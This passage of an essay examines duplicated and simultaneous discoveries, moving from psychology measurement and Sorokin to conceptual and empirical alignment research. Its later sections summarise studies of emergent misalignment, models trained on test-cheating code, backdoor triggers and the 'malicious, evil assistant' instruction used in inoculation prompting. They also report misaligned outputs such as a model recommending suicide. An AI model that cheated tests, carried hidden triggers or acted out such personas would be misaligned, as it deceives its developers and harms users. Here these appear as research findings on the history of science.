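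The counts depend on how similar two scales must be to count as the same. Wulff and Mata set their cutoffs by assuming that the collection contains between 5 and 100 real constructs, and they admit that this is arbitrary. But they report a similar ratio of jingles to jangles with other cutoffs. So in this collection, a reader who trusted the labels would more often treat different things as the same than fail to notice that two scales measure the same thing.

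Most of the 164 pairs are also poor examples of independent rediscovery, because the two scales share at least one statement in all but seven pairs. For example, a conscientiousness scale and an organization scale share seven statements, including "follow a schedule". Two people who take the same statements from a common pool and give them different names haven't independently invented the same scale.

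### Sorokin's complaint

In *Fads and Foibles in Modern Sociology and Related Sciences* (1956), the Harvard sociologist Pitirim Sorokin accused younger colleagues of "amnesia" about earlier work and a "discoverer's complex" that led them to announce old ideas as new. For example, one writer had credited a contemporary with starting "social physics", which Sorokin traced to ancient Greece and Rome. He also claimed that Buddhist logicians had anticipated the modern semanticists' motto, "the map is not the territory", by about two thousand years. Critics of interpretability research, which studies what happens inside AI models, have made a similar complaint about renamed ideas.

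Sorokin blamed this partly on newcomers from other fields, especially statisticians, who assumed that sociology contained little they needed to read. He also thought graduate students spent so much time learning tests and statistical techniques that they had little left for the literature. If he was right, researchers can share methods and still not know what their predecessors found. They might then be more likely both to duplicate each other's work and to repeat old work unknowingly.

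Sorokin's book is a polemic, though, and he had a personal stake in it. One of his main targets was Talcott Parsons, whose basic concepts he considered practically identical to his own. Parsons had been an instructor in Sorokin's courses, and two other sociologists he accused of forgetting his work had been his graduate students. They may have learned the ideas they repeated from him. The sociologist Ellsworth Faris also complained that claims Parsons presented as new were decades old, so the charge was not just a personal grievance.

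Sorokin's idea of a match was also extremely loose. He credited medicine men, yogis and the founders of monastic orders with the principles and techniques behind Freud's interpretation of dreams and modern personality tests. By that standard, almost any field would seem to be full of rediscoveries.

### Duplicated findings or duplicated names

The evidence from psychology shows duplicated names much more clearly than duplicated findings. Overlapping scales are instruments, but they can lead to a duplicated finding, as when one team reports that grit predicts who will finish school and another, unaware of this, reports the same about conscientiousness. This probably happens, but Wulff and Mata didn't look for it.

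Similar wording doesn't prove that two scales measure the same thing, either. *What are we really measuring?* argues that the way psychologists word their statements can determine which ones seem to belong together, whatever mental processes lie behind the answers. An embedding of the same statements could mislead in the same way. Some apparent duplicates may also reflect real differences in theory. *Proliferation of measures contributes to advancing psychological science* gives the example of psychopathy, which has many measures because psychologists have many theories of what it is. *Beyond redundancy* warns that psychologists who look mainly for redundancy can easily mistake this diversity for needless repetition.

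We also can't assume that mature sciences produce fewer surplus names. In *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle*, Wulff and Mata note that chemists have discarded more proposed elements than the 118 now in the periodic table. Chemists may differ from psychologists mainly in how well they discard surplus names. If so, a comparison based on current textbooks would greatly understate how many such names chemists have produced.

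A fair test would start with random samples of findings from a field with strong consensus, such as structural biology, and one with less, such as personality psychology. Someone would rewrite each finding as a question, a method and a result, without the field's terms. Specialists would spend equal time searching older work for the same finding, and count a rediscovery only if the later researchers seemed not to know of the earlier one. *Detecting jingle and jangle fallacies by identifying consistencies* (2024) proposes a related method. It involves recording the theory, methods, design and results of many studies, then looking for different approaches that repeatedly give more similar results than chance would explain.

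The specialists would probably miss more matches in psychology. To estimate how many, the organizers could add known rediscoveries to both samples and see what share the specialists caught. If psychology still had more repeated findings after adjusting for missed matches and the size of each literature, that would be good evidence that weak consensus increases unnoticed rediscovery. If psychology only had more names for each finding, its researchers would not be repeating each other's work more often than the biologists.

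## Conceptual alignment work

Alignment researchers often call their field pre-paradigmatic. Some think the work of its leading theorists hardly overlaps, while others complain that newcomers keep proposing the same few ideas. Nobody seems to have counted duplicated results in conceptual alignment work, but its researchers argue about the field in public, and the history of at least one of their results is well documented.

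### Whether the label fits

A field is usually called pre-paradigmatic because its researchers lack common concepts, theories and methods. Dovetail's wiki entry *Pre-paradigmatic* applies the label to alignment as a whole and to its branch agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents, goals and decisions are. Many of the research problems Dovetail itself works on are about finding definitions. For example, researchers still disagree about what an agent is and what it would mean for one to be well behaved.

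Conceptual alignment researchers also have no agreed test of progress. Much of the field is about AI systems far more capable than today's, so an experiment on a current model can settle a dispute only among people who expect the result to carry over. Some researchers think a method that works on current models will probably work on their successors, and others think its success tells us almost nothing. In complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute, a reader can usually judge a paper without knowing who wrote it, because it contains a familiar kind of result, such as a faster algorithm. With an alignment post, the reader may have to learn the writer's whole view of the problem before seeing why the post is supposed to matter.

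Still, Dovetail holds that researchers agree on a cluster of problems for which agent foundations needs a paradigm. In the pair-counting model, researchers who agree on problems could be rivals even without shared methods or standards. The number of rivals depends on how narrow the problems are. For example, two people can both work on how to build a machine that doesn't resist being switched off without ever getting similar results.

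Calling alignment pre-paradigmatic also treats it as one field. Kuhn thought a paradigm belongs to a group of practitioners, sometimes a very small one, and alignment has several such groups. The AI safety researcher Thomas Kwa counts five clusters, which he identifies with Nate Soares, Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and David Bau. We expect more duplication within these clusters than between them, as with other competing schools.

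Kwa also thinks many of his colleagues have misunderstood how to work in a pre-paradigmatic field. They are often advised to put a lot of effort into explaining their own frames, as a step toward a paradigm. Kwa replies that, on his reading of Kuhn, one approach wins because it solves problems that its rivals already consider important, not because rival schools talk until they settle on an average of their views. He therefore advises researchers to find out which problems the other clusters care about and work on those with their own methods. If many people took this advice, they would work on the same few widely recognized problems, and duplication might rise well before the field had a paradigm.

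Some people doubt that Kuhn is the right guide, because he wrote mostly about sciences that try to understand nature, whereas alignment researchers want to build something. They think the Apollo program is a better comparison, because everyone agrees on the goal and is unsure only of the means. But Apollo's managers could divide up the work and assign the parts. Nobody does this for alignment, and researchers can share a goal without knowing what their colleagues are doing. For conceptual work, the label "pre-paradigmatic" seems to describe methods and standards of evidence fairly well, and problems less well.

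### Researchers who don't "stack"

Soares, who for years ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for alignment theory, has given the best-known testimony for low duplication. He wrote that alignment researchers don't seem to "stack", meaning that a team four times as large couldn't finish the job in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, each skilled newcomer with a vision of how to solve the problem sets off in a new direction. He named five people with their own research programs, including Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and John Wentworth, and saw no real synergy among them. He had also tried and failed to get several people capable of leading research to lead it in the same direction. He thinks two researchers seldom look in the same place because the space of possible approaches is huge and few people have any intuition about where to look.

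Researchers whose efforts don't stack may still be duplicating each other. If two of them independently prove the same theorem, the second proof saves no time. Soares would have seen the same lack of synergy if his five visionaries had been working on the same ideas under different names. His claim that they go in different directions does bear on duplication, but it is his impression of a handful of people. He also picked them in a way that favors the claim, since he separates people with a vision from those who do incremental work. Someone who extended Christiano's program would probably have counted as a helper rather than a visionary.

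Soares was mainly worried about time. In what he called a crappy toy model, every vision would eventually succeed, but only after 30 years of work, so adding visionaries would not bring the solution any closer. A reader objected that this depends on treating the 30 years as fixed. Suppose instead that each person has the same small chance of success every day, with an average wait of 30 years. The first of n people to succeed then does so after

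30/n

years on average. Five people working separately would need six years, the same as if they had shared the work perfectly. But this holds only if their chances of success are independent. If all five are following the same path and it is a dead end, they will all fail together.

Other readers thought Soares had generalized from the wrong people. One pointed out that several groups were working on interpretability and scalable oversight (supervising AI systems on tasks that people can't easily check), and that both areas had grown quickly. This work is much easier to divide into parallel projects, but most of it involves experiments on models, so it is a weak counterexample if Soares's claim is about conceptual work.

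A different reply blamed the culture of the online forums where alignment researchers publish. In a conventional academic field, reviewers expect a paper to build on earlier work, even if the author has a slightly more elegant version of her own. On the forums, people enjoy reinventing ideas and get more credit for it. The reply suggested that alignment researchers might have understood agency and predictive systems several years sooner if they had built on the work of the neuroscientist Karl Friston. If this is right, duplication may be part of the reason researchers fail to build on each other's work, although most of what they duplicate comes from outside the field.

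### The same first ideas

Wentworth, one of Soares's five, describes beginners very differently. In *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* (johnswentworth, 2022), he argued against a policy of funding nearly everyone who wants to try alignment research. Because their bets are not closely correlated, venture capitalists can afford to back many startups that fail. Wentworth thinks this approach doesn't work in alignment because most newcomers begin with the same ideas. He guesses that about 75 percent of those who come from machine learning first suggest training an AI to help align AI, for example by interpreting another model's internals, finding problems in another model's plans or helping design an aligned system.

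He warns that these impressions are subjective and tentative. They may also exaggerate the overlap. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who comments as evhub, replied that such suggestions aren't bad ideas but are really "entire research topics unto themselves". If each of 20 newcomers has a 75 percent chance of proposing the popular idea, we should expect about 107 of the 190 possible pairs to share it. If that idea is really ten equally attractive topics, we should expect only about 11 pairs to share one. Even then, two people on the same topic could do quite different projects.

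Wentworth reports that newcomers with other backgrounds converge on other ideas. People with a bent for theory, or with training in older kinds of AI, tend to reinvent versions of inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine works out what people want from how they behave. His own first idea, in notes from about 2016 and 2017, was a variant of a cooperative form of this method.

This pattern is less of a problem for the argument from Kuhn than it may seem. Newcomers from machine learning have no paradigm for alignment, but they have all learned to solve problems by training a model, so they propose doing the same here. Those who learned other methods propose other solutions. People can therefore bring a paradigm from a mature field into one that has none, and duplicate each other's work there, much as shared equipment led Kleist and Musschenbroek to invent the Leyden jar independently.

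### From first ideas to developed ones

Soares and Wentworth could both be right, because they describe different stages of research. Someone who has heard only that AI could be dangerous will ask obvious questions, such as whether we can see what a model is thinking, whether we can keep it from becoming an agent, and whether some easy trick avoids the problem. Thousands of people could ask these independently. But a researcher developing an answer has to make a long series of further choices, and two people who began with the same idea can diverge at any of them.

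Suppose any two of 100 researchers have a 56 percent chance of starting with the same idea, as Wentworth's 75 percent implies. About 2,780 of the 4,950 pairs will then share a first idea. If each project requires five further choices, and two researchers who have agreed so far have a one-in-three chance of agreeing on the next, only about 11 pairs will agree on all five. High duplication of first ideas is therefore compatible with very low duplication of finished work, though the numbers here are invented.

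Selection would increase the contrast. Wentworth estimates that newcomers take about five years to get from their first idea to something plausibly useful. Those who never get beyond a common idea don't become visionaries, so Soares would not have included them. Few people publish a plan after a colleague talks them out of it, so most duplicated first ideas probably leave no record.

Training could, however, make researchers think more alike. Wentworth helped train about a dozen researchers in the summer of 2022, and one exercise taught them to predict what he or Yudkowsky would say about an idea. Commenting on his post, the researcher Jan Kulveit suspected that such habits had already harmed the field, because too many people had learned to think in a crude version of Yudkowsky's terms. Wentworth replied that his trainees kept their own views separate from their model of his, and that some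 would correctly predict his objection and still disagree with it. Another commenter, GeneSmith, worried that if the teachers shared a mistaken assumption, hearing a plausible explanation for it would make the mistake harder for students to notice.

These worries apply to the ideas researchers reject as well as the ones they adopt. If everyone learns the same five objections, they may all avoid the same approaches and crowd onto those that remain. About three years after the post, a commenter called foodforthought argued that this happens to insiders at the start of any field, who share analogies, tools and tastes as well as hypotheses, and put a great deal of effort into a tiny corner of what they could explore. Soares, by contrast, saw the field as a few people scattered over a huge space. Insiders can probably look scattered to each other and bunched together to an outsider, because insiders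 and outsiders notice different features of the work.

### Program equilibrium

One conceptual result allows a better test, because several people published it and we know something about what each had read. It concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Defecting scores higher whatever the other player does, so two selfish players will both defect and get 1 point each.

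Now suppose that each player submits a computer program to make the choice, and that each program can read the other's code. If both players submit the same program, which cooperates with an exact copy of itself and otherwise defects, both get 3 points. A player who switches to any other program will face a defector and get at most 1 point, so neither has a reason to switch.

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces this program to works by the economist Preston McAfee (1984), J. V. Howard (1988), the economist Ariel Rubinstein (1998) and the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz (2004). The four works almost certainly contain the same idea, since the program is only a line or two long. It is less certain whether the four writers found it independently.

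McAfee's paper was unpublished, and *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Howard, 1988) does not cite it, so Howard probably didn't know of it. Howard does cite a 1983 *Scientific American* column by Douglas Hofstadter, who was interested in whether players who reason alike should cooperate. McAfee may have read the same column. Rubinstein credited Howard for the construction and also cited McAfee, so his version is not an independent discovery.

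*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) is a borderline case. Tennenholtz got the idea from thinking about software agents that act for people on the internet, and from the fact that a computer can both run a program and compare it, as a file, with other files. He mentions "Howard and Danielson" only once, for their discussion of conditional moves, and refers readers to an online encyclopedia. So he knew that others had discussed something similar, but he seems not to have known how close they had come to his idea. He also went beyond the one game, proving that players in any such game can use programs to reach any possible outcome that gives each player at least the payoff the others could hold that player to.

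Even specialists took a while to work out who introduced the concept of program equilibrium. An early version of *Program Equilibrium*, by van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, credited Tennenholtz. The journal version (2011) credits Howard with introducing the concept and Tennenholtz with formalizing it further.

Members of LessWrong, a forum where much conceptual alignment work appears, then found the idea yet again and called it "quining cooperation", after programs that can reproduce their own code. In 2012 one of them announced the overlap in *AI cooperation is already studied in academia as “program equilibrium”*. He and Patrick LaVictoire, a mathematician he had asked for help, had both searched the literature without the right keywords and found nothing. He came across the earlier work by accident, apparently while looking for papers on decisions with limited computing time. One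 of the papers he found also contained something close to another forum member's idea about how programs could coordinate their choices.

This is unnoticed rediscovery, as with the forecasting theorem. It also limits how much credit the forum deserves for the basic program, because if nobody there had thought of it, alignment researchers could have taken it from economics once somebody learned the economists' name for it. But most of the discoverers worked in other fields, so this isn't evidence that alignment researchers often duplicate each other.

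### Better programs for the same game

The later, more difficult programs have a different history. The simple program defects against any opponent whose code differs from its own by even one character. A more robust program cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two copies of this program cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on the other's, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Under this theorem, if a formal system can prove that a statement is true if it is provable, then it can prove the statement itself. The system can prove that the two copies will cooperate if there is a proof that they will, because each is written to cooperate when it finds such a proof. It can therefore prove that they will cooperate, and they do.

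*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) traces this approach to unpublished work by Vladimir Slepnev, which Barasz and colleagues developed in a 2014 paper. The forum member who had found so much overlap in 2012 knew of no academic version of the approach. This fits the idea that simple ideas are often duplicated while developed ones rarely are, although two earlier failed searches had shown that not finding an academic version is weak evidence that none exists.

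In 2019 Oesterheld proposed a third approach, based on simulation. His program cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, but sooner or later one simulation cooperates outright and all the others copy it. If ε is 0.1, this takes ten levels on average. An opponent that always defects gets 4 points with probability ε and 1 point the rest of the time, or on average

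4ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 3ε.

This is no better than the 3 points from cooperating as long as ε is at most 2/3.

These could count as one discovery or three. They have the same purpose, which makes them one by the standard of functional equivalence that Li and colleagues use, but they work in completely different ways. Oesterheld also showed that programs of the second and third kinds cooperate with each other under suitable settings, while the original program defects against both kinds. Someone who wanted only a robust way for programs to cooperate would therefore have needed just one of Slepnev's and Oesterheld's results, but both add to our understanding of what logic or simulation can achieve.

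*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) generalizes Oesterheld's program to reach a much wider range of outcomes. It also proves that simulation can't reach every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem unless the programs share a source of random numbers. The paper cites all four of the early works, so a newcomer who starts from it will not miss them as the forum's members did. She will also find much the same open questions as other researchers, which may make them more likely to duplicate each other's work at the same time.

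### Three other candidates

The best candidate for simultaneous duplication comes from decision theory. In a 2009 LessWrong post, the programmer Wei Dai proposed what became known as updateless decision theory. In 2010 the philosopher Christopher Meacham published an article on what he called cohesive decision theory. Both theories recommend acting on the plan that looked best before any evidence came in.

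For example, suppose that someone who can reliably predict your choices tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks you for $100. If it lands heads, he gives you $10,000, but only if he predicts that you would have paid after tails. Once the coin has landed tails, you can only lose by paying. Judged beforehand, however, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

so both theories tell you to pay.

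Dai and Meacham were writing for communities that seldom read each other, and journal articles take time to appear, so they may well have been working on this at the same time. Their theories share a principle, but Dai's treats a decision as the output of a program, so an agent must also consider every other place where the same program is running. This looks like a multiple discovery only if we count the shared principle rather than the whole theory.

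Two closely related proposals from 2018 fail the test because the second was made with knowledge of the first. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues suggested penalizing an AI system for making possible states of the world harder to reach, so that a robot crossing a room would avoid breaking a vase. A few months later, Alexander Turner suggested penalizing changes in the system's ability to achieve a range of other goals, and compared his proposal with theirs. His work is an example of one alignment researcher building on another, which Soares thought was rare.

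The idea that language models simulate characters seems to have been discovered independently only in part. In September 2022 a writer called janus argued on LessWrong that a language model is best understood as a simulator, which can produce many characters without being any of them. That December the computer scientist Jacob Andreas argued that models trained to predict text can come to represent the beliefs and goals of the people who might have written it. The two may have reached a similar idea independently, though Andreas's claim was narrower and easier to test by experiment. Murray Shanahan and colleagues described chatbots as role players in 2023, but they cited janus, so their work doesn't count as a third discovery.

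### A small field with shared reading

The small number of clear multiples could be due to how few people were working on alignment, rather than to the lack of a paradigm. The forum post *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* estimated that there were about 300 alignment researchers, compared with perhaps 100,000 people working on machine learning capabilities. In the pair-counting model, the larger group could spread evenly over 50,000 problems and each researcher would still have two expected rivals. The 300 alignment researchers would have that many only if they worked on about 150 problems.

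Conceptual work on the most capable systems may involve far fewer people. *PSA*, a post by two people who work on AI safety but not on alignment, argues that almost nobody is directly trying to work out how to align superintelligent AI, though they admit that which projects count is debatable. On a narrow definition, the field might be so small that even researchers who agreed completely about methods and standards would have almost no rivals. Even if duplication were rare among a few dozen people, it could become common if a thousand more joined them.

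Many alignment researchers read the same forum, which also complicates the evidence. As in other close-knit fields, shared reading draws researchers to the same problems but helps them avoid repeating each other's work. When two of them publish similar ideas, we often can't tell whether they reached them independently, because an idea may have passed between them in a comment or conversation that neither remembers.

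A forum helps its members notice each other's ideas, but does much less to help them find earlier work by economists or philosophers. We should therefore expect regular readers to complete relatively little work that duplicates each other's, even if they often start with the same ideas, and to unknowingly rediscover results from other fields more often. Program equilibrium fits this pattern, but it is only one case, and we know about it because a forum member came across it while looking for something else.

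## Empirical alignment work from 2024 to 2026

Researchers who do conceptual alignment work share a forum and many concerns, but they have few common methods and no agreed test of progress. Researchers who run experiments on trained models now have some common methods and some agreed tests. If the argument from Kuhn is right, the experimenters should reach the same results at the same time more often than the theorists do, and more often than they did a few years ago. Nobody seems to have measured this, but several papers from 2025 include unusually open accounts of who else was working on the same thing.

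### Convergence in language processing and AI research

Natural language processing went through a comparable change in the 1990s, when researchers adopted statistical methods and began to reuse the same collections of text. Jurgens, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Citation Classification for Behavioral Analysis of a Scientific Field*, looked for signs of growing consensus in how authors cite each other. They reasoned that authors who expect a challenge cite a lot of other work to defend their own, while those whose colleagues already accept the problem and the method can cite a few standard papers.

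Jurgens and colleagues trained a program on 1,969 citations that annotators had sorted by purpose, such as giving background, using someone's method or comparing results. They then ran it on 134,127 citations from nearly forty years of papers. Comparisons became much rarer over that time (their correlation with the year was −0.90), and authors increasingly compared their work with the same few papers. In 1991, authors compared their parsers (programs that work out the grammar of a sentence) with those in a scattered group of papers that each got at most three citations that year. By 2000, most comparisons were with a small core of papers. The researchers concluded that the field was becoming a rapid-discovery science, as Collins used the term.

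The program mislabeled many individual citations, with an accuracy score of 0.59 out of 1. Citation habits also depend on space, and defensive citations rose slightly around 2010, when the main conferences stopped limiting the length of reference lists. In a growing field, well-known papers collect more citations each year even if nobody's opinions change. But growth doesn't easily explain why authors made fewer comparisons.

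*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) gives a similar account of AI research as a whole, based on 45 interviews, archives and 90,000 papers from 1993 to 2018. Early AI researchers resembled the students of light before Newton. They disagreed about what intelligence is, and the leading figures each built a school around their own answer. One of them, John McCarthy, said, "We tend to have these separate empires." Funding collapsed in the late 1980s, and DARPA, the American defense research agency, then began to pay for progress on benchmarks, which are standard tasks with example data and a score. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet easily won an image recognition contest. From 2013 the number of papers on deep learning (the use of large neural networks) rose sharply, while research on rival approaches stagnated.

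Koch and Peterson attribute part of this to career incentives. If a paper's importance depends on its score, the safest project is a small improvement on the best-scoring method. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* adds that benchmarks and deep learning reinforced each other. Large neural networks excel at accuracy, which is what benchmarks measure, and they are so opaque that reviewers find it hard to judge them any other way.

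AI researchers therefore converged without agreeing on a theory. François Chollet, a prominent developer of deep learning software, told Koch and Peterson, "We don't really have theory." A benchmark gives researchers a shared problem and way to tell who has solved it, even if they don't understand why the solution works. In the pair-counting model, that is enough to increase duplication.

Neither study counted multiples, which are hard to count on a shared benchmark because two teams' scores don't reliably show whether they used the same method. *Position* (2026), which argues that machine learning researchers should value ideas over scores, warns that the winning method often depends on the choice of test, and that random variation between training runs can be larger than a reported gain. Two teams that report the same improvement may therefore both owe it to chance.

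### What alignment researchers came to share

Alignment researchers quickly came to share models and tests. Anyone can now download and retrain an open-weight model, meaning one whose developers have published the numbers that determine its behavior. Many groups use the same few model families, such as Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, and the same standard tests of whether a model follows instructions or refuses harmful requests.

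Alignment researchers also share models deliberately trained to misbehave, which they call "model organisms" after the mice and fruit flies used in biology. The best-known method for making one comes from Jan Betley and colleagues, who in February 2025 trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment and published their data and test questions, which many later teams reused.

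Funders also publish lists of problems. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, invited proposals in 21 research areas and planned to spend about $40 million on them. Applicants who agree on little else may choose projects from the same list. But the areas are broad enough that two people can work in the same one without competing.

The number of researchers also grew. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, up from 300 in 2022. At that rate of growth, there would be about 750 in 2026. Even if researchers were divided among problems in the same proportions as before, the expected number of pairs working on the same problem would be about six times the 2022 figure, and each researcher would have about two and a half times as many others working on the same problem.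 A rise in duplication since 2022 would therefore be weak evidence that consensus caused it.

### Inoculation prompting

The clearest case of simultaneous duplication in alignment research is inoculation prompting, a way to train a model on bad examples without teaching it bad habits. Suppose a company wants a model to write code, but its example solutions all cheat by returning the exact answers that a visible test expects. A model trained on them will learn to cheat. Inoculation prompting keeps these solutions but changes the requests, so that each one explicitly asks for code that passes the visible test and fails on other inputs. The trained model then cheats much less on ordinary requests than it would have without the change.

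Two teams published this technique in October 2025. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tried to teach a model only one of two traits that appear together in its training data. They rewrote the answers to a set of math questions in capitalized Spanish and trained GPT-4.1 on them. When they put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before each training example, the trained model answered new questions in English, but often still in capitals. They also found that training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets.

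Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, addressed a different problem, which is that developers often can't fix a flawed way of judging a model's answers. They changed the instructions to match the flaw. They tested this on small open-weight models in four settings: code that cheats, restaurant reviews with a misleading pattern, flattery about math answers, and rude arguments from Reddit. In every setting, at least some of the new instructions reduced the unwanted behavior without much loss of the skill they wanted to teach.

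Both teams also arrived at much the same explanation. Training changes a model more when an example surprises it. If the model already gives the example's answer a probability p, the usual measure of its error is

−ln p.

An answer with a probability of 0.001 has an error of 6.9, while one with a probability of 0.5 has an error of 0.7. Instructing a model to speak Spanish makes a Spanish answer more probable, so training puts less pressure on the model to speak Spanish everywhere.

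Each paper calls the other concurrent work. Wichers and colleagues write in their acknowledgments that Daniel Tan suggested the name when they discovered the two teams were testing the same idea. According to *Inoculation prompting*, the forum post that announced both papers, the teams found out about each other too late for merging to make sense. They agreed on a name and a joint release instead. Wichers and colleagues submitted their paper on 6 October 2025 and revised it later that month.

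Because the teams arranged the common date, we can't use it to judge how close together they made the discovery. The common name is also misleading, because one team borrowed it from the other. If the teams had never spoken, they would probably have published under two names, and a search for shared new terms, like the one by Painter and colleagues, would then have missed the case. A third paper from the same month, by Ariana Azarbal and colleagues, describes a closely related technique for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and calls it "recontextualization". It shares three authors with the paper by Wichers and colleagues, however, so it isn't a third independent discovery.

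Tan's and Wichers's teams shared some influences. Betley and colleagues had reported that a model trained on insecure code did not become misaligned if the requests said the code was for educational purposes. Tan co-wrote that paper, and Wichers and colleagues cite it as an earlier demonstration of their technique. In July 2025, another group had published a related method, which pushes a model's internal state toward an unwanted trait during training so that training puts less pressure on the model to learn it. Tan and colleagues also thank Samuel Marks, who co-wrote Wichers's paper, for feedback, although we don't know when he gave it. The two teams seem to have invented the technique independently, using published hints that any alignment researcher could have followed.

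Either team's work alone would have been enough for the technique to appear in 2025. Their other results overlap less. Only Tan and colleagues tested the technique against backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. They found that an instruction could stop a backdoor from working without naming its trigger, as long as it mentioned that an unusual word would set off the bad behavior. Wichers and colleagues found a way to choose an instruction. In four of five tests, the instructions that brought out the most bad behavior before training also tended to work best during training, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. Small changes in wording could still matter a great deal. Telling a model to "behave" as if the user's answer was correct worked, while telling it to "respond" as if it was correct worked poorly.

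The two teams' results also differed. Tan and colleagues found that a simple instruction to be malicious worked poorly when only half of the examples were malicious. Wichers's team got good results after training a model on an equal mix of honest and cheating code, with an instruction to cheat before every example. Members of the two teams compared these findings in the comments on *Inoculation prompting*, and one suggested follow-up experiments. Duede and Evans think that researchers rarely confirm each other's findings by accident, because they usually set out to do so, but these two teams did confirm a finding by accident and also learned where it might fail.

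*Inoculation Prompting*, the paper by Tan's team, still appeared at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, in 2026, despite being one of two papers on the same idea. By late September 2026, more than 40 forum posts and comments had linked to the joint announcement. Two of the posts, both about applying the idea at an earlier stage of training, went up two minutes apart on 15 September, which looks more like another coordinated release than a coincidence.

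Other follow-up papers started from the same published technique but addressed different questions. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that models trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction still misbehave under some harmless-looking instructions, which Tan and colleagues had also noticed. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* finds that the technique rarely gets a model to correct a user's false claim, and *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* finds that it doesn't interfere with another alignment method.

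### Explanations of emergent misalignment

Several teams published work on emergent misalignment in June 2025, about four months after Betley and colleagues described it. Two of the teams traced the misalignment to something inside the models.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI studied GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). A language model turns each word or part of a word it processes into a long list of numbers called activations. The team used a sparse autoencoder, a second neural network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few "features" from a dictionary of 2.1 million. Many of these features correspond to something a person can recognize, such as sarcasm. The team compared the features before and after training GPT-4o on bad advice or insecure code, and picked 1,000 candidates based on how much their activity had increased. They then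 added each candidate to the original model's activations to see whether it caused misbehavior, and narrowed the candidates to ten.

The most effective feature activated most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the team called it the "toxic persona". Adding it to ordinary GPT-4o made the model malicious, and subtracting it from misaligned models made them behave better. The team suggests that models learn to imitate many kinds of characters from the text they first train on, and that later training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, along with the rest of those characters' behavior.

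Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues used a simpler method on smaller open-weight models. They averaged a model's activations over misaligned answers and over aligned answers, then took the difference:

v = average(misaligned) − average(aligned).

According to Wang and colleagues, adding v to an aligned model makes it misaligned, and removing v from various misaligned models makes them more aligned.

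Both teams therefore found a direction in a model's activations that controls emergent misalignment. It is harder to decide whether they made the same discovery, because GPT-4o and the smaller models have different activations and nobody can directly compare the two directions. The OpenAI team could also say what its feature seemed to represent, while the other team's direction was a difference between averages, which doesn't come with an interpretation. The two results count as one discovery by the loose standard of functional equivalence, but a reader who cares most about the persona explanation would probably count two.

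Other findings from that month also overlapped. Wang and colleagues, Turner's team and a team led by James Chua all found emergent misalignment in models trained on data other than insecure code. Wang's team, for example, trained models to give bad advice about health, law, cars and other subjects. Wang's and Chua's teams both found it in reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, and both noticed that the written reasoning sometimes revealed the misalignment.

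These results are parallel follow-ups to one published finding rather than separate inventions. The teams had all read Betley and colleagues, which raised the obvious question of why a model trained on insecure code would start to recommend crimes. The paper also supplied the data and questions for investigating this. Wang and colleagues, for example, took their 44 test questions from it. The golden rule of growth has a similar history, except that economists took about five years to get from the shared model to the first duplicate results, while the alignment researchers took about four months.

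Any one of the June teams was probably easy to replace, at least for its main result, but that doesn't mean everyone working on emergent misalignment was. Betley and colleagues may not have been easy to replace, because they found something that hardly anyone was looking for. Wang and colleagues credit them with the discovery and mention no rival. In Stigler's terms, the Betley paper turned an implicit problem into an explicit one, and the duplication began only after that.

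Someone else might still have found emergent misalignment before long. Wang and colleagues report that OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4o for internal use to answer every request, however harmful, and that it sometimes recommended suicide to people who had asked for ordinary advice. The team thinks this was probably another case of training in one area affecting behavior in others. A researcher investigating that model might have made the same discovery by a different route. Since the paper by Betley and colleagues spread quickly, we can't tell how long an independent discovery would have taken.

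*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes the earlier studies of activations as a "convergent literature" and adds to them by identifying the persona before anyone has trained a misaligned model. A feature found only in models that already misbehave could be a by-product of the misbehavior rather than its cause. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), from the following month, finds that the same kinds of features, including those for sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, grow stronger in every misaligned model it examines, although most of the features that changed had no obvious connection to alignment. The two papers share a subject but answer different questions. No pair of alignment papers from 2026 seems to be both as close and as well documented as the inoculation prompting case.

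### Old ideas under new names

Work on sparse autoencoders was also duplicated. In September 2023 Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues used them to find understandable features in language models, and in October Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published a similar study. Both teams could draw on a December 2022 interim report in which Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge had tried the method on a small scale. This was another parallel follow-up, although far fewer people were working on the problem than on emergent misalignment two years later.

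The underlying idea predates the alignment literature on it by a quarter of a century. Wang and colleagues trace it to a 1997 paper on sparse coding by the vision researchers Bruno Olshausen and David Field, and to work from 2018.

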